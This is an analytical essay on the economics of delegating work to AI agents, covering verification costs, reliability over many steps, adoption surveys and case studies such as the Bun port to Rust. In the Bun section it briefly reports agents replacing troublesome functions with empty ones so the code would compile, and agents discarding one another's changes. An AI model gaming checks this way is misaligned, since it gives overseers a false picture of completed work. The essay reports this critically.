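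GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models win more often. The calculation also understates the model's value, since experts rated most of its losing work as usable or better. But it leaves out *L*, as the paper acknowledges. The graders judged roughly 3% of GPT-5's failures, or just under 2% of all tasks, to be catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis. The saving was about $55 per task. An average loss of about $3,000 per missed catastrophic failure would cancel that saving if reviewers caught none of them, but the loss would have to average about $30,000 if they caught nine in ten.

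### How much checking to buy

The formula treats the cost of a check and its catch rate as separate numbers, but a firm can usually raise the catch rate by checking for longer. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, models this with an equation from search theory. The chance of finding an error within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find one. Each extra minute therefore adds less to the chance of finding the error than the minute before.

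On this curve, if $15 of checking catches 60% of wrong payments, catching 92% costs about $40, as much as the clerk's entire cost. The total is lowest, at about $65, when the firm spends about $45 on checking, so looking harder at each payment can't make the agent cheaper than the clerk. The firm would need a different kind of check, such as software that compares every payment with the purchase order and the supplier's known bank details. For the code change, the $60 check is already close to the best amount.

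Lijo also shows that a worker who checks only as much as is worthwhile lets errors through at a constant rate as the model improves, until the model is so reliable that checking is no longer worthwhile. Until then, a better model only reduces the time spent checking. The threshold is the error rate equal to κ, the average time it takes to find an error, divided by the extra time it takes to deal with a missed error rather than repair a caught one. If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that was missed, the threshold is 0.85%.

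A firm can't get that error rate from a leaderboard. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below 0.85%, it would have to audit 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. The payment example would require auditing about 260 payments with the same result. A busy accounts department might process that many in a day, but a laboratory may never run 260 comparable projects, so repetitive work has an advantage regardless of how hard it is.

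Such audits can be used to set a rule for releasing an AI's output. In *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026), experts judge the AI's output on pilot tasks, and their judgements are used to set a threshold for an automatic verification score. The system then releases the first output that passes the threshold, or hands the task to a person if none passes within the allowed number of attempts. This reduces the average effort spent on checking, but only for tasks that resemble the pilot tasks.

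Without such a rule, reviewers become the bottleneck. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a team's review capacity doesn't grow when its agents produce more patches. A reviewer with forty changes to approve in a morning may start to skim, which lowers *d* while *k* seems to improve.

Lijo tested what happens when a checker trusts the drafter too much. An AI reviewer compared AI-written briefs with company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafter's error rate was a tenth of its true rate, the reviewer checked 7 fewer of the 9 figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none before. The experiment had no human reviewers, so it is indirect evidence about people. It applies more directly to firms that plan to have one agent check another.

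### Reliability over many steps

If a task has *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *q*, and any failure ends the task, the chance of finishing is *q* to the power *n*. The simulated attack in AISI's April test had 32 steps. An agent with a 99% success rate per step would finish a task of that length about 73% of the time, and one with a 95% rate would finish about 19% of the time. To finish 80% of the time, an agent would need a success rate of about 99.3% per step.

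These odds improve if an agent notices failed steps and tries them again. Suppose an agent succeeds at 95% of steps, notices 90% of its failures and gets one more try at each of those. Its effective success rate per step rises to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 99.3%, and its chance of completing 32 steps rises from 0.19 to about 0.79, with no change in its basic skill. A second try only helps if the first did no lasting harm, which is the case on AISI's ranges but not with payments. The same agent could be much more reliable in one kind of work than in another for this reason alone.

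Data on how success falls with task length give some support to the idea that recovery from mistakes matters. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argued that METR's data fitted a constant risk of failure for each minute a task would take a human. Doubling a task's length would then square the chance of success, for instance from 50% to 25%. To Ord, this suggested that agents recovered poorly from mistakes.

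Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that found that the risk of failure falls over the course of a task for every model. Hamilton estimates that if agents succeed at a task 50% of the time, they would succeed at one twice as long about 35% of the time, instead of the 25% that a constant risk would imply. The risk fell even faster for humans.

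This is consistent with agents repairing their mistakes, but doesn't prove it. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks and failed every time on another third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. With such a mix, a run that hasn't failed in the first hour is more likely to be on a task the agent can do, so the measured risk of failure falls even if the agent never recovers from a mistake. If that explains the drop, a firm with repetitive work could learn which tasks the agent always completes and delegate only those.

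Long chains of AI steps also reduce checking. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a sequence of steps in which AI can do several consecutive steps while a person checks only the final output. If the check fails, the AI repeats the whole run, so the expected human time is the time for one check divided by the product of the steps' success rates.

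In one example, an AI succeeds at three consecutive steps with probabilities 0.95, 0.3 and 0.9. If each step is assigned separately, the first two take less human time when a person does them, and the whole job takes 35.4 units of human time. If the AI does all three steps and a person spends 4 units checking each attempt at the end, the job takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6 units. The AI gets the second step, even though it fails at it 70% of the time, because giving that step to a person would interrupt the AI's sequence of steps.

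The order of the work therefore matters too. In another example, a job has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If the two kinds alternate, the firm uses no AI, but if the suitable steps are next to each other, it delegates both. Consistent with this, Demirer and colleagues found in data on how people use Anthropic's models that a step was more likely to go to AI in workflows where AI also did the neighbouring steps.

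Their model assumes, though, that the final check always detects a failed run and that a failed run wastes only the time spent checking it. In the delegation formula, this means *d* is 1 and *L* never arises. That is a fair approximation for a data analysis but would be dangerous for a batch of payments.

### The 50% and 80% horizons

Headlines about time horizons usually give the 50% figure. In early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A year later, in March, METR (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour.

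The gap between models' 50% and 80% horizons seems to have grown from fourfold to about tenfold, but the increase may be due to the method. METR fits a smooth curve to each model's results, and a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% estimate and lowers the 80% one. With other reasonable curves, recent models' 50% horizons fall by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rise by up to 100%. If both changes applied in full to Opus 4.6, the gap would shrink back to roughly fourfold. Excluding the publicly available tasks also lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

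Many jobs need a success rate far above 80%. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 99% horizon (the task length at which a model succeeds 99% of the time) would be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or 10 minutes for Opus 4.6. But Ord notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. In a January note, METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon properly would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length. Its current suite has 228 tasks in total. METR acknowledged when it released the suite that only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have measured human completion times.

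Even if the figure were exact, a model with an eight-hour horizon couldn't do an employee's eight-hour day, and METR gives several reasons. The task times come from people with little background knowledge of the task, like a new hire or an outside contractor, and an experienced employee does more in the same time. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and security, and horizons differ widely between domains. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve working with other people and meeting standards that no program can score.

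METR's January note adds that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work a firm can automate. An agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take longer to fix.

### The rest of the process

A delegated task is usually part of a longer process. If agents make a share *s* of the process instant and the rest takes as long as before, the whole process speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − *s*), a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Automating half the process makes it at most twice as fast, automating 80% makes it at most five times faster, and automating 95% makes it at most twenty times faster. Lijo applies the law to GDPval, where review takes about a quarter of the time an expert needs to do the task, so even a perfect GPT-5 would have made the work at most 3.6 times faster. The possible speedup would be smaller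 for a drug candidate that has to spend months in animal tests, or a container that spends three weeks at sea.

Quality imposes a similar limit. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. It treats the value of an output as dependent on the quality of all its tasks multiplied together. If ten tasks each reach 90% of full quality, the combined quality is only 35%, and perfecting one task raises it to just 39%. If any task is botched, the whole output is ruined. Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a cook who follows most of the steps of a recipe.

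In such a firm, *L* includes the value of everyone else's work on the product, so a careless delegation costs much more than the task is worth. But the model also contains a reason to delegate. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies a worker with a fixed amount of time, who can do the remaining tasks better when a machine takes over one. Suppose the worker divides eight hours equally between four tasks, and the quality of each is proportional to the hours spent on it. The four qualities multiply to 2 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 16. If a machine takes one task and does it only half as well as the worker did, the worker can spend 2⅔ hours on each of the others, and the result rises to about 19.

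Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to automate several tasks together or none, even when the technology improves smoothly. Demirer and colleagues also find sudden jumps in automation, since a small gain in reliability can make it worthwhile to automate a longer chain of tasks. If they are right, a domain might show almost no delegation for years and then a lot within months. The two models give similar results partly because both assume that firms choose the cheapest of a limited number of arrangements, so I wouldn't count them as independent evidence.

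Charles Jones applies the same reasoning to whole economies. Computers have inverted matrices very quickly for decades, he writes, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the slow remaining tasks weak links and argues that growth will accelerate only after machines have taken over the vast majority of them. According to Conversable Economist (2026), Jones expects modest effects on growth in the medium term, even though he accepts that AI will keep improving very fast. Mako's forecast could therefore be right that agents will reach many industries and still overstate how much those industries would produce as a result.

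AI researchers tend to expect much more than economists do. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes most of the disagreement to weak links. His example of the economists' view comes from *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary paper whose figures imply output only about 4% higher by 2040. The main question is how many links stay weak. If agents and robots can soon do nearly every task in a process, the 1/(1 − s) limit will no longer matter much. Jones also warns that harm can come before the last link is automated, because an attacker needs to break only one.

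### Delegating too early

Firms may delegate work to agents before doing so is cheaper, because a competitor that uses agents may promise faster service, or investors may ask why the company still employs so many clerks. Some of this pressure belongs in the formula. If customers actually leave because payments are slow, keeping the clerk has an extra cost. Once that cost passes about $78 per payment, delegation is cheaper even after counting the cost of the agent's errors.

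Delegation is more troubling when the decision-maker doesn't bear the whole loss. In the payment example, a manager who bears less than about $1,090 of each $5,000 loss gains by delegating, and the firm, its customers or its insurer covers the rest.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models workers in an organisation who choose how much to delegate to AI and how carefully to check its output. They weigh their own effort against their own rewards and penalties, while the institution has more at stake. Even workers who are neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI can rationally delegate too much and check too little if they are poor at spotting errors, which leaves the institution worse off than before it had AI. A worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of work delegated, so the best choice is to delegate everything or nothing, and a slight improvement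 in the AI can switch it from one to the other.

Huang and colleagues model workers and their employer rather than rival firms, but the same logic applies when a firm can pass its losses on to others. Legal liability has the opposite effect because it returns the loss to whoever chose to delegate. Early delegation is therefore most likely where errors surface late and are hard to trace to the firm that made them.

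### A predicted order

The table scores typical work in the four domains from 1 (an obstacle to delegation) to 3 (favourable to it). The scores are rough judgements, and someone who knows a particular industry well might change several by a point.

| | Software development | Scientific research | Supply chains | Financial operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital access | 3: code and tools are online | 2: data often online, equipment often not | 1: records scattered across many firms | 3: mostly online, behind strict permissions |
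| Verification cost | 3: automatic tests | 1: experiments are slow | 2: results appear in days or weeks | 2: totals must match, but fraud is hard to spot |
| Reversibility | 3: restore the old version | 3: drop the hypothesis | 2: easy until the goods leave | 1: hard once money leaves |
| Loss per error | 2: large in live systems | 2: wasted months | 2: shortages or surplus stock | 1: potentially very large |
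| Legal responsibility | 3: usually light | 2: safety and ethics rules | 2: contracts and customs | 1: heavy regulation |
| Physical steps | 3: none | 1: many in laboratories | 1: central to the work | 3: almost none |

Adding up the columns would be misleading, because a single bad score can prevent delegation. In the payment example, the $5,000 loss prevented it even though the agent was reliable and the work was fully digital.

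Software development should come first by a clear margin, followed by research done entirely on a computer. Such research avoids the low scores given to work that needs equipment or physical steps, an expert's time is expensive, and a wrong idea usually does less damage than a wrong payment. Financial operations should come third, with agents matching invoices and drafting ledger entries well before they release money without approval. Supply chains and laboratory work should come last, although agents could take on supply planning and reordering much sooner than work that involves lorries.

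The order of the middle two, finance and research, is the least certain. Finance has so many similar transactions that a firm could collect its 260 clean audits quickly, while research questions differ too much for audits to build up that fast. Competitive pressure could also move finance earlier in the order, unless regulators make firms pay for their agents' mistakes.

The fair test is which work agents complete without a person approving the steps, since firms can buy agents and still review everything they do. The prediction would fail if banks routinely let agents release payments alone while software companies still had a person approve every code change. It would also be in doubt if agents ran warehouses and freight before they ran data analyses, because physical steps and scattered records would then matter much less than assumed in the table.

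## Where agents are in use today

Data on the use of agents come from the companies that supply the models, public code libraries where developers publish tools for agents, and surveys of firms. The first two sources show software far ahead of every other field, while the surveys show smaller differences between fields. Survey estimates of the share of firms using AI of any kind range from under a fifth to more than two thirds.

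### Activity by field

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (an agent's individual requests to use a tool) from the company's public API, which customers use to run its models inside their own products. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few percent at most.

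A supplier's data covers only its own customers, whereas *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) counts the tools that developers publish for anyone's agents. Merlin Stein, of AISI and the University of Oxford, collected tools built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets agents from different companies connect to the same outside software. A small program called an MCP server offers one or more tools, such as one that searches for concert tickets or one that sends cryptocurrency. Stein found 19,388 working server definitions, with 177,436 tools between them, published from November 2024 to February 2026. A language model sorted the tools into fields, and human checkers agreed with its choice 78% of the time.

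Software and other IT work made up 67% of the tools and 90% of the server downloads. Business management, finance and customer service, which Stein counts as one field, made up 18% of tools and 5% of downloads. Scientific research and technical analysis made up 5% of tools and 3% of downloads. Logistics falls into a residual group with healthcare, industry, public safety and a few other fields, which together made up 5% of tools and 1% of downloads.

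A download shows that someone installed a server, but an agent may never have called it. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers and warns that they may mostly show what developers are trying out. On Smithery, a registry that records some actual use, IT's share was 80% instead of 90%. General-purpose tools are harder to correct for, because an agent can use the same browser tool to book a container or reconcile an account. The number of tools also depends on how easy they are to make. By February 2026, 62% of new servers showed signs that a coding agent had helped write them.

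Stein also compares his results with other usage data. The table includes three of those datasets, from Anthropic's API, OpenRouter (a marketplace that sells access to many developers' models) and Comet (a browser agent from the search company Perplexity). The first row gives each field's share of the world's workers.

| | Computing and mathematics | Science | Office and administrative work |
|---|---|---|---|
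| Workers worldwide | 1.8% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| Comet, share of queries | 30.4% | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Anthropic's API, share of use | 51.7% | 4.6% | 15.1% |
| OpenRouter, share of tokens | 58.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% |
| Public agent tools, share of downloads | 92.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

Science accounts for a small share of use, but a large one relative to the number of scientists. In the first three datasets, its share of use is eight to ten times its share of workers, while the same ratio for office work ranges from below one to about three. Some of this "scientific" use may come from students or hobbyists, since the figures are grouped by task rather than by the user's job.

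The size of software's lead depends heavily on what is counted. If a software task takes ten times as many tool calls as the average task elsewhere, software could make up half of all calls but only one task in eleven. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample over-represents work with long sequences of calls, such as repeated edits to files. Counting people avoids this problem, and computing still had 28.8% of Comet's users. Software's lead is therefore real, but half of all tool calls does not mean half of the work that agents do.

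Product catalogues show a similar pattern. According to Stein, an earlier index of 67 agent systems found that about three quarters specialised in software engineering or in operating a computer. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers only 30 widely used systems but describes each in more depth, including its legal terms, technical capabilities, degree of autonomy and safety testing. Such an index can help a firm understand a product before buying it, but it is less useful for measuring how widely agents are used, because it counts each product once regardless of how many customers it has.

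### How much people leave to the agent

The prediction that AI will run operations on its own depends more on how closely people watch agents than on how often they use them. Anthropic's best evidence on how closely people watch agents comes from Claude Code, its programming agent, where the company can follow a session from start to finish.

The median turn, the time an agent works unattended before it stops, lasts about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. That seems right but incomplete. A purely technical cause should have produced a jump with each new model, but the longest turns also became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as the number of users doubled, so their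 length also depends heavily on who is using the product.

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model of that period, at nearly five hours. A time horizon measures how long the work takes humans, and an agent may do several hours of human work in 45 minutes. The gap between the estimate and a 45-minute turn is therefore not proof of a huge unused capacity.

People approve fewer of Claude Code's actions as they gain experience with it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeds 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to stop approving each action and watch for trouble instead. Claude Code asks questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These figures cover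 only programming, though, where a person can quickly see that a test has failed.

Across the wider sample of API calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, which is a fairly mild example. Anthropic used its own model to make these judgements. Manual checks found that the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the 73% is an upper limit.

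Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). Approving every step of a long task takes a lot of time, and the people who delegate such tasks may have the most practice using agents. This could explain why involvement was lower on complex tasks despite the risk of errors.

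Agents' tools have also shifted from reading to acting. Stein sorts tools by whether they let an agent perceive something, reason about it or change it. The share of downloads going to tools that make changes rose from 27% to 65% over the 16 months he studied, and most of the increase came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer. Editing a file counts as a change, and most of the tools that make changes support work of medium consequence, such as systems administration.

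Agents with more power to act have not always been allowed to run for longer. Stein cites a survey of 306 people who build or run agents, in which 68% typically allowed no more than ten steps before a person stepped in. By comparison, the simulated network attack in AISI's April test had 32 steps.

Anthropic's own data also do not show a uniform trend towards autonomy. Its Economic Index reports track what people do with its models, and for the March edition Anthropic (2026) studied a week of use in February. People collaborated with the model in 53% of conversations in its chat product, up from 52% in November, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Over the same period, the share of API use in which the model did the work alone fell sharply, partly because of how the index classifies workflows. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) added a survey of users and a label for what each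 conversation produces. These additions should eventually make it easier to tell finished work from a long discussion about it.

### Counting firms

One customer can make millions of tool calls, so counting calls doesn't show how many firms use agents. For *The state of AI in 2026*, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations, the figure stayed at 22%.

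About 37% of respondents attributed some of their organisation's operating profit to AI, roughly the same share as the year before, and about one in five said that running costs had limited their use. The extra agents may be too new or too few to affect profits, or the cost of running and checking them may absorb the savings. The survey can't show which of these explanations apply because its profit question covers all AI, not just agents.

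A firm counts as scaling agents even if only one department does so, which is why the figures for single functions are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* lists 12% for IT, 11% for knowledge management (finding and organising what a firm already knows), 10% for software engineering and 3% for manufacturing. The figure for software depends on how the question is asked. When Tinkoff and colleagues asked the same respondents about coding agents as a type of tool, about 20% reported scaling them.

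The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey asks a sample of about 1.2 million businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Each business receives the questionnaire every twelve weeks. The share answering yes was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The consultancy Kent Applied has collected every wave since then, and its *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives 17.3% for mid-November 2025, 21.8% for late July 2026 and 24.6% for early October.

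The programmer Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, reports that since 19 October, following an executive order, the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". In the next two survey waves, 24.2% and 25.0% of firms said they did, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many people. A change in November 2025 mattered far more, when the Bureau stopped asking about AI in "producing goods or services" and began asking about "any of its business functions". Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share reporting AI use rose from around 12% in September 2025 to around 30% in February 2026, and much of that rise must come from the wording. Under the broader question, the share then reached about 40% by October.

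*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 117,000 responses to an extra set of Census questions, a response rate of around 10%. It puts AI use for the same period at 18% of firms, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees. The second figure is more useful for questions about jobs, because most firms are small and most people don't work in them.

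At the high end of adoption estimates, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms actively used AI. A similar share of the executives regularly used it themselves, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment or productivity over three years. A firm can count as an AI user in this survey without having given any task to an agent.

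Surveys that cover both AI and agents show that far fewer businesses use agents. Goldman Sachs surveyed small-business owners who had completed its training programme. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* reports that 86% of them used AI in 2026, but only 18% of those users had agents. If the same proportion held for all US firms that use AI, fewer than one in twenty US firms would be using agents. This is a very rough guess, and larger firms are clearly further ahead, but it is a better starting point for Mako's forecast than the 69%.

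The Census data give some indication of how soon firms will adopt AI. When firms answered the extra questions around the end of 2025, their plans implied that 22% would be using AI within six months, and by late July 21.8% were. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match for plans made at the start of 2025. Firms seem to predict their AI use fairly well six months ahead, and they have been planning steady growth rather than a sudden switch.

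### The observed order and the predicted one

Software accounts for the most agent use in the data. This fits the argument that agents are adopted first where errors do less harm and work is easier to check, but software would probably have come first even if its output were hard to check, because programmers build the agents, understand their own work best and tend to try new tools early. Anthropic considers it an open question whether other fields will follow the same pattern, since checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort.

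Knowledge management is a better test, because it has no automatic tests and no special connection to programmers. Its place near the top of McKinsey's list fits reasonably well with the argument that agents are used where mistakes do little harm and are easy to catch. A poor summary of an internal document usually does little damage, and the employee who asked for it will often notice. In the Census data, likewise, the most common uses among firms that have adopted AI are sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). But 66% of users rely on AI only to assist with tasks, so these figures reflect people getting help from AI more than delegating work to agents.

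Whether research or finance ranks higher depends on how one counts. Stein's business and finance category has more than three times as many tools as science, but it also covers customer service and online shops. Relative to the number of workers, science seems to be ahead. In the survey of agent builders that Stein cites, finance and banking (44%) was close behind technology (48%), although only 69 people answered that question. Finance could account for many deployments but only a small share of tool calls if its agents take few steps.

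Part of finance has moved earlier than the cost argument predicts. Anthropic's model rated groups of similar tool calls from 1 to 10 for how independently the agent seemed to act. Cryptocurrency trading for profit scored 7.7, while releasing bug fixes to live web applications scored 4.8 and moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory 2.9. Stein found that the number of MCP servers that could make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. This 34-fold increase was slightly less than the 36-fold growth in all agent tools over the same period. Still, high-stakes financial occupations had more tools for taking action than expected for their level of risk.

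People trading their own cryptocurrency have probably adopted agents sooner than banks because they bear any losses themselves and have no compliance department to satisfy, whereas a bank answers to customers and regulators for every wrong payment. The prediction that finance would adopt agents after software and research still holds for work like the banks', but it was too broad to apply to all of finance. Anthropic can't tell whether the trades in its data were real or simulated.

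Work with physical goods ranks last or close to last in most of the data. Distribution, production and sourcing were the business functions least likely to use AI in the Census survey. Manufacturers of cars, aircraft and semiconductors are exceptions, and told McKinsey that they used agents mainly in supply chains, inventory and production. Firms in McKinsey's survey that used AI of any kind in supply chain management were also more likely to report lower costs than firms using it in most other functions. The slow start in logistics fits the predicted order, in which scattered records and physical steps make the work hard to hand over even where the savings would be worthwhile.

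## Software development

Software development comes first in the predicted spillover largely because agents' work there is easy to check and undo. A change exists as text from the first request to the final release, automatic tests can check it within minutes, and version-control systems such as Git record it separately so that programmers can reverse it.

Some AI companies report that AI now writes most of their code. Google put the share at 75% in April 2026, and Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged (added to the main version of its programs) in May. Both companies produced these figures themselves, and both sell coding agents. These shares don't show whether AI replaced human work or added to it. For example, if programmers still write the 100 lines they wrote before and agents add 400, the AI share is 80%.

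### One change, step by step

Suppose a travel site shows the wrong departure times on the night the clocks go back. A developer first has to specify what the site should do. An agent can draft the specification, but a person decides whether "1:30" that night means the first 1:30 or the second. Mistakes in the specification are the hardest to notice, because the agent may write code and tests that follow the same wrong instruction, and every test will then pass.

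Agents can write most of the code alone. The compiler reports many kinds of error within seconds, but the tests catch only the errors that someone thought to test for. For example, if no test covers the change to daylight saving time, a fix that handles it incorrectly will pass. The agent can write the missing test, but it may repeat the same misunderstanding there.

Next, the agent opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the change. Traditionally, another developer reads it, asks for corrections and approves it, though AI reviewers now do some of this work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations with AI projects and found traces of AI in 17% of pull requests by the end of the study. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without these traces. The rate for AI pull requests was typically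 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted results by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Among the most automated contributors, whom the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agentic tools came into use, so agents explain at most part of why it is low.

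Review can be even thinner in open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI were closed without an explicit review. Projects approved these pull requests faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little stake in the code than when they came from core members.

People usually decide when to package merged changes into a release. A release can fail because a user's computer differs from the developer's. Once the program is running, errors show up as crashes, complaints or damaged data. Agents can read the error reports and propose fixes, but someone still has to decide whether to withdraw the release while users wait.

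### The Bun port

A striking public example of agents doing a large software project is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code and has over 22 million monthly downloads. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated 535,496 lines in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner supervised about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 agents running at a time. He works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of the company's Fable 5 model.

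He first spent about three hours with the model writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the translation and two others looked for faults. These reviewers saw the change but not the first agent's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Another agent then applied the corrections. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full translation took about two days. None of it worked yet, so the agents went on to fix roughly 16,000 compiler errors and then the failing tests.

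The agents wrote the code, but the project as a whole was not autonomous. Sumner spent most of the 11 days monitoring the workflows, and when agents went wrong, he changed their instructions instead of repairing the code by hand. Early on, agents sharing a working copy ran commands that hid or discarded one another's changes. Later, when he told them to make the code compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones.

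He merged the port only after the entire test suite passed on all six platforms, with no tests deleted or skipped. On one version of Linux, the suite had 60,624 tests containing 1.39 million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, which neither version of the program was written in, so they worked equally well on both. Unlike a company building a new product, the team already had a thorough way to check its work and could use the existing program as an unusually complete specification.

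Model usage cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers about a year, but he says the team would never have spent that year on it. The port is therefore better evidence that agents make new projects practical than that they replaced three engineers.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, faults in things that had worked before, and the team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. One kind of check always runs in Zig, but Rust removes it from release builds. An agent copied one that contained a necessary update, so the update disappeared too and some web pages failed to reload. In another case, an agent left a placeholder value of 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right number. This cut the number of file names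 Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Real projects hit the new limit, and an old indexing error then crashed the program. The crash happened despite over a million passing checks and two AI reviewers.

Sumner also reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs and that Anthropic's Claude Code has run on it since 17 June. Willison (2026) confirmed the second claim by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code. This establishes that the port is widely used, but not how many faults remain.

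### A company that doubled its pull requests

Bun and its test suite were exceptional. For ordinary work, the best evidence comes from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

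Other things changed during those months, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same month whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by about 1.46, with a jump of about 12% when a developer first used AI and a further gain of about 31% as use accumulated (1.12 × 1.31 ≈ 1.46). Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI, put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The evidence that AI increased output is fairly secure, but the size of the increase remains uncertain.

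The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to meet the target for pull requests. They also produced more features and more bug fixes. Extra working days accounted for at most a fifth of the increase in output. The gain was much larger in code repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, not statistically significant), and was largest of all for managers, many of whom had previously written little code.

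Reviewers took on much of the extra work. The company's pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but approved twice as many other changes without comment as before.

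Merge rates fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share of changes that developers later reverted did not change. The AI reviewers may have caught as many errors as people had, or much of the earlier human review may have caught very little. Defects may also take longer to surface than the study lasted. The data are consistent with all three explanations, but they make a sudden collapse in quality unlikely.

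In April 2026 the company spent $856 per developer on Claude Code, or roughly $19 per pull request. The agent's cost (*c*) in the delegation formula is therefore small compared with the cost of a programmer's time, and the result depends mainly on the cost and quality of checking.

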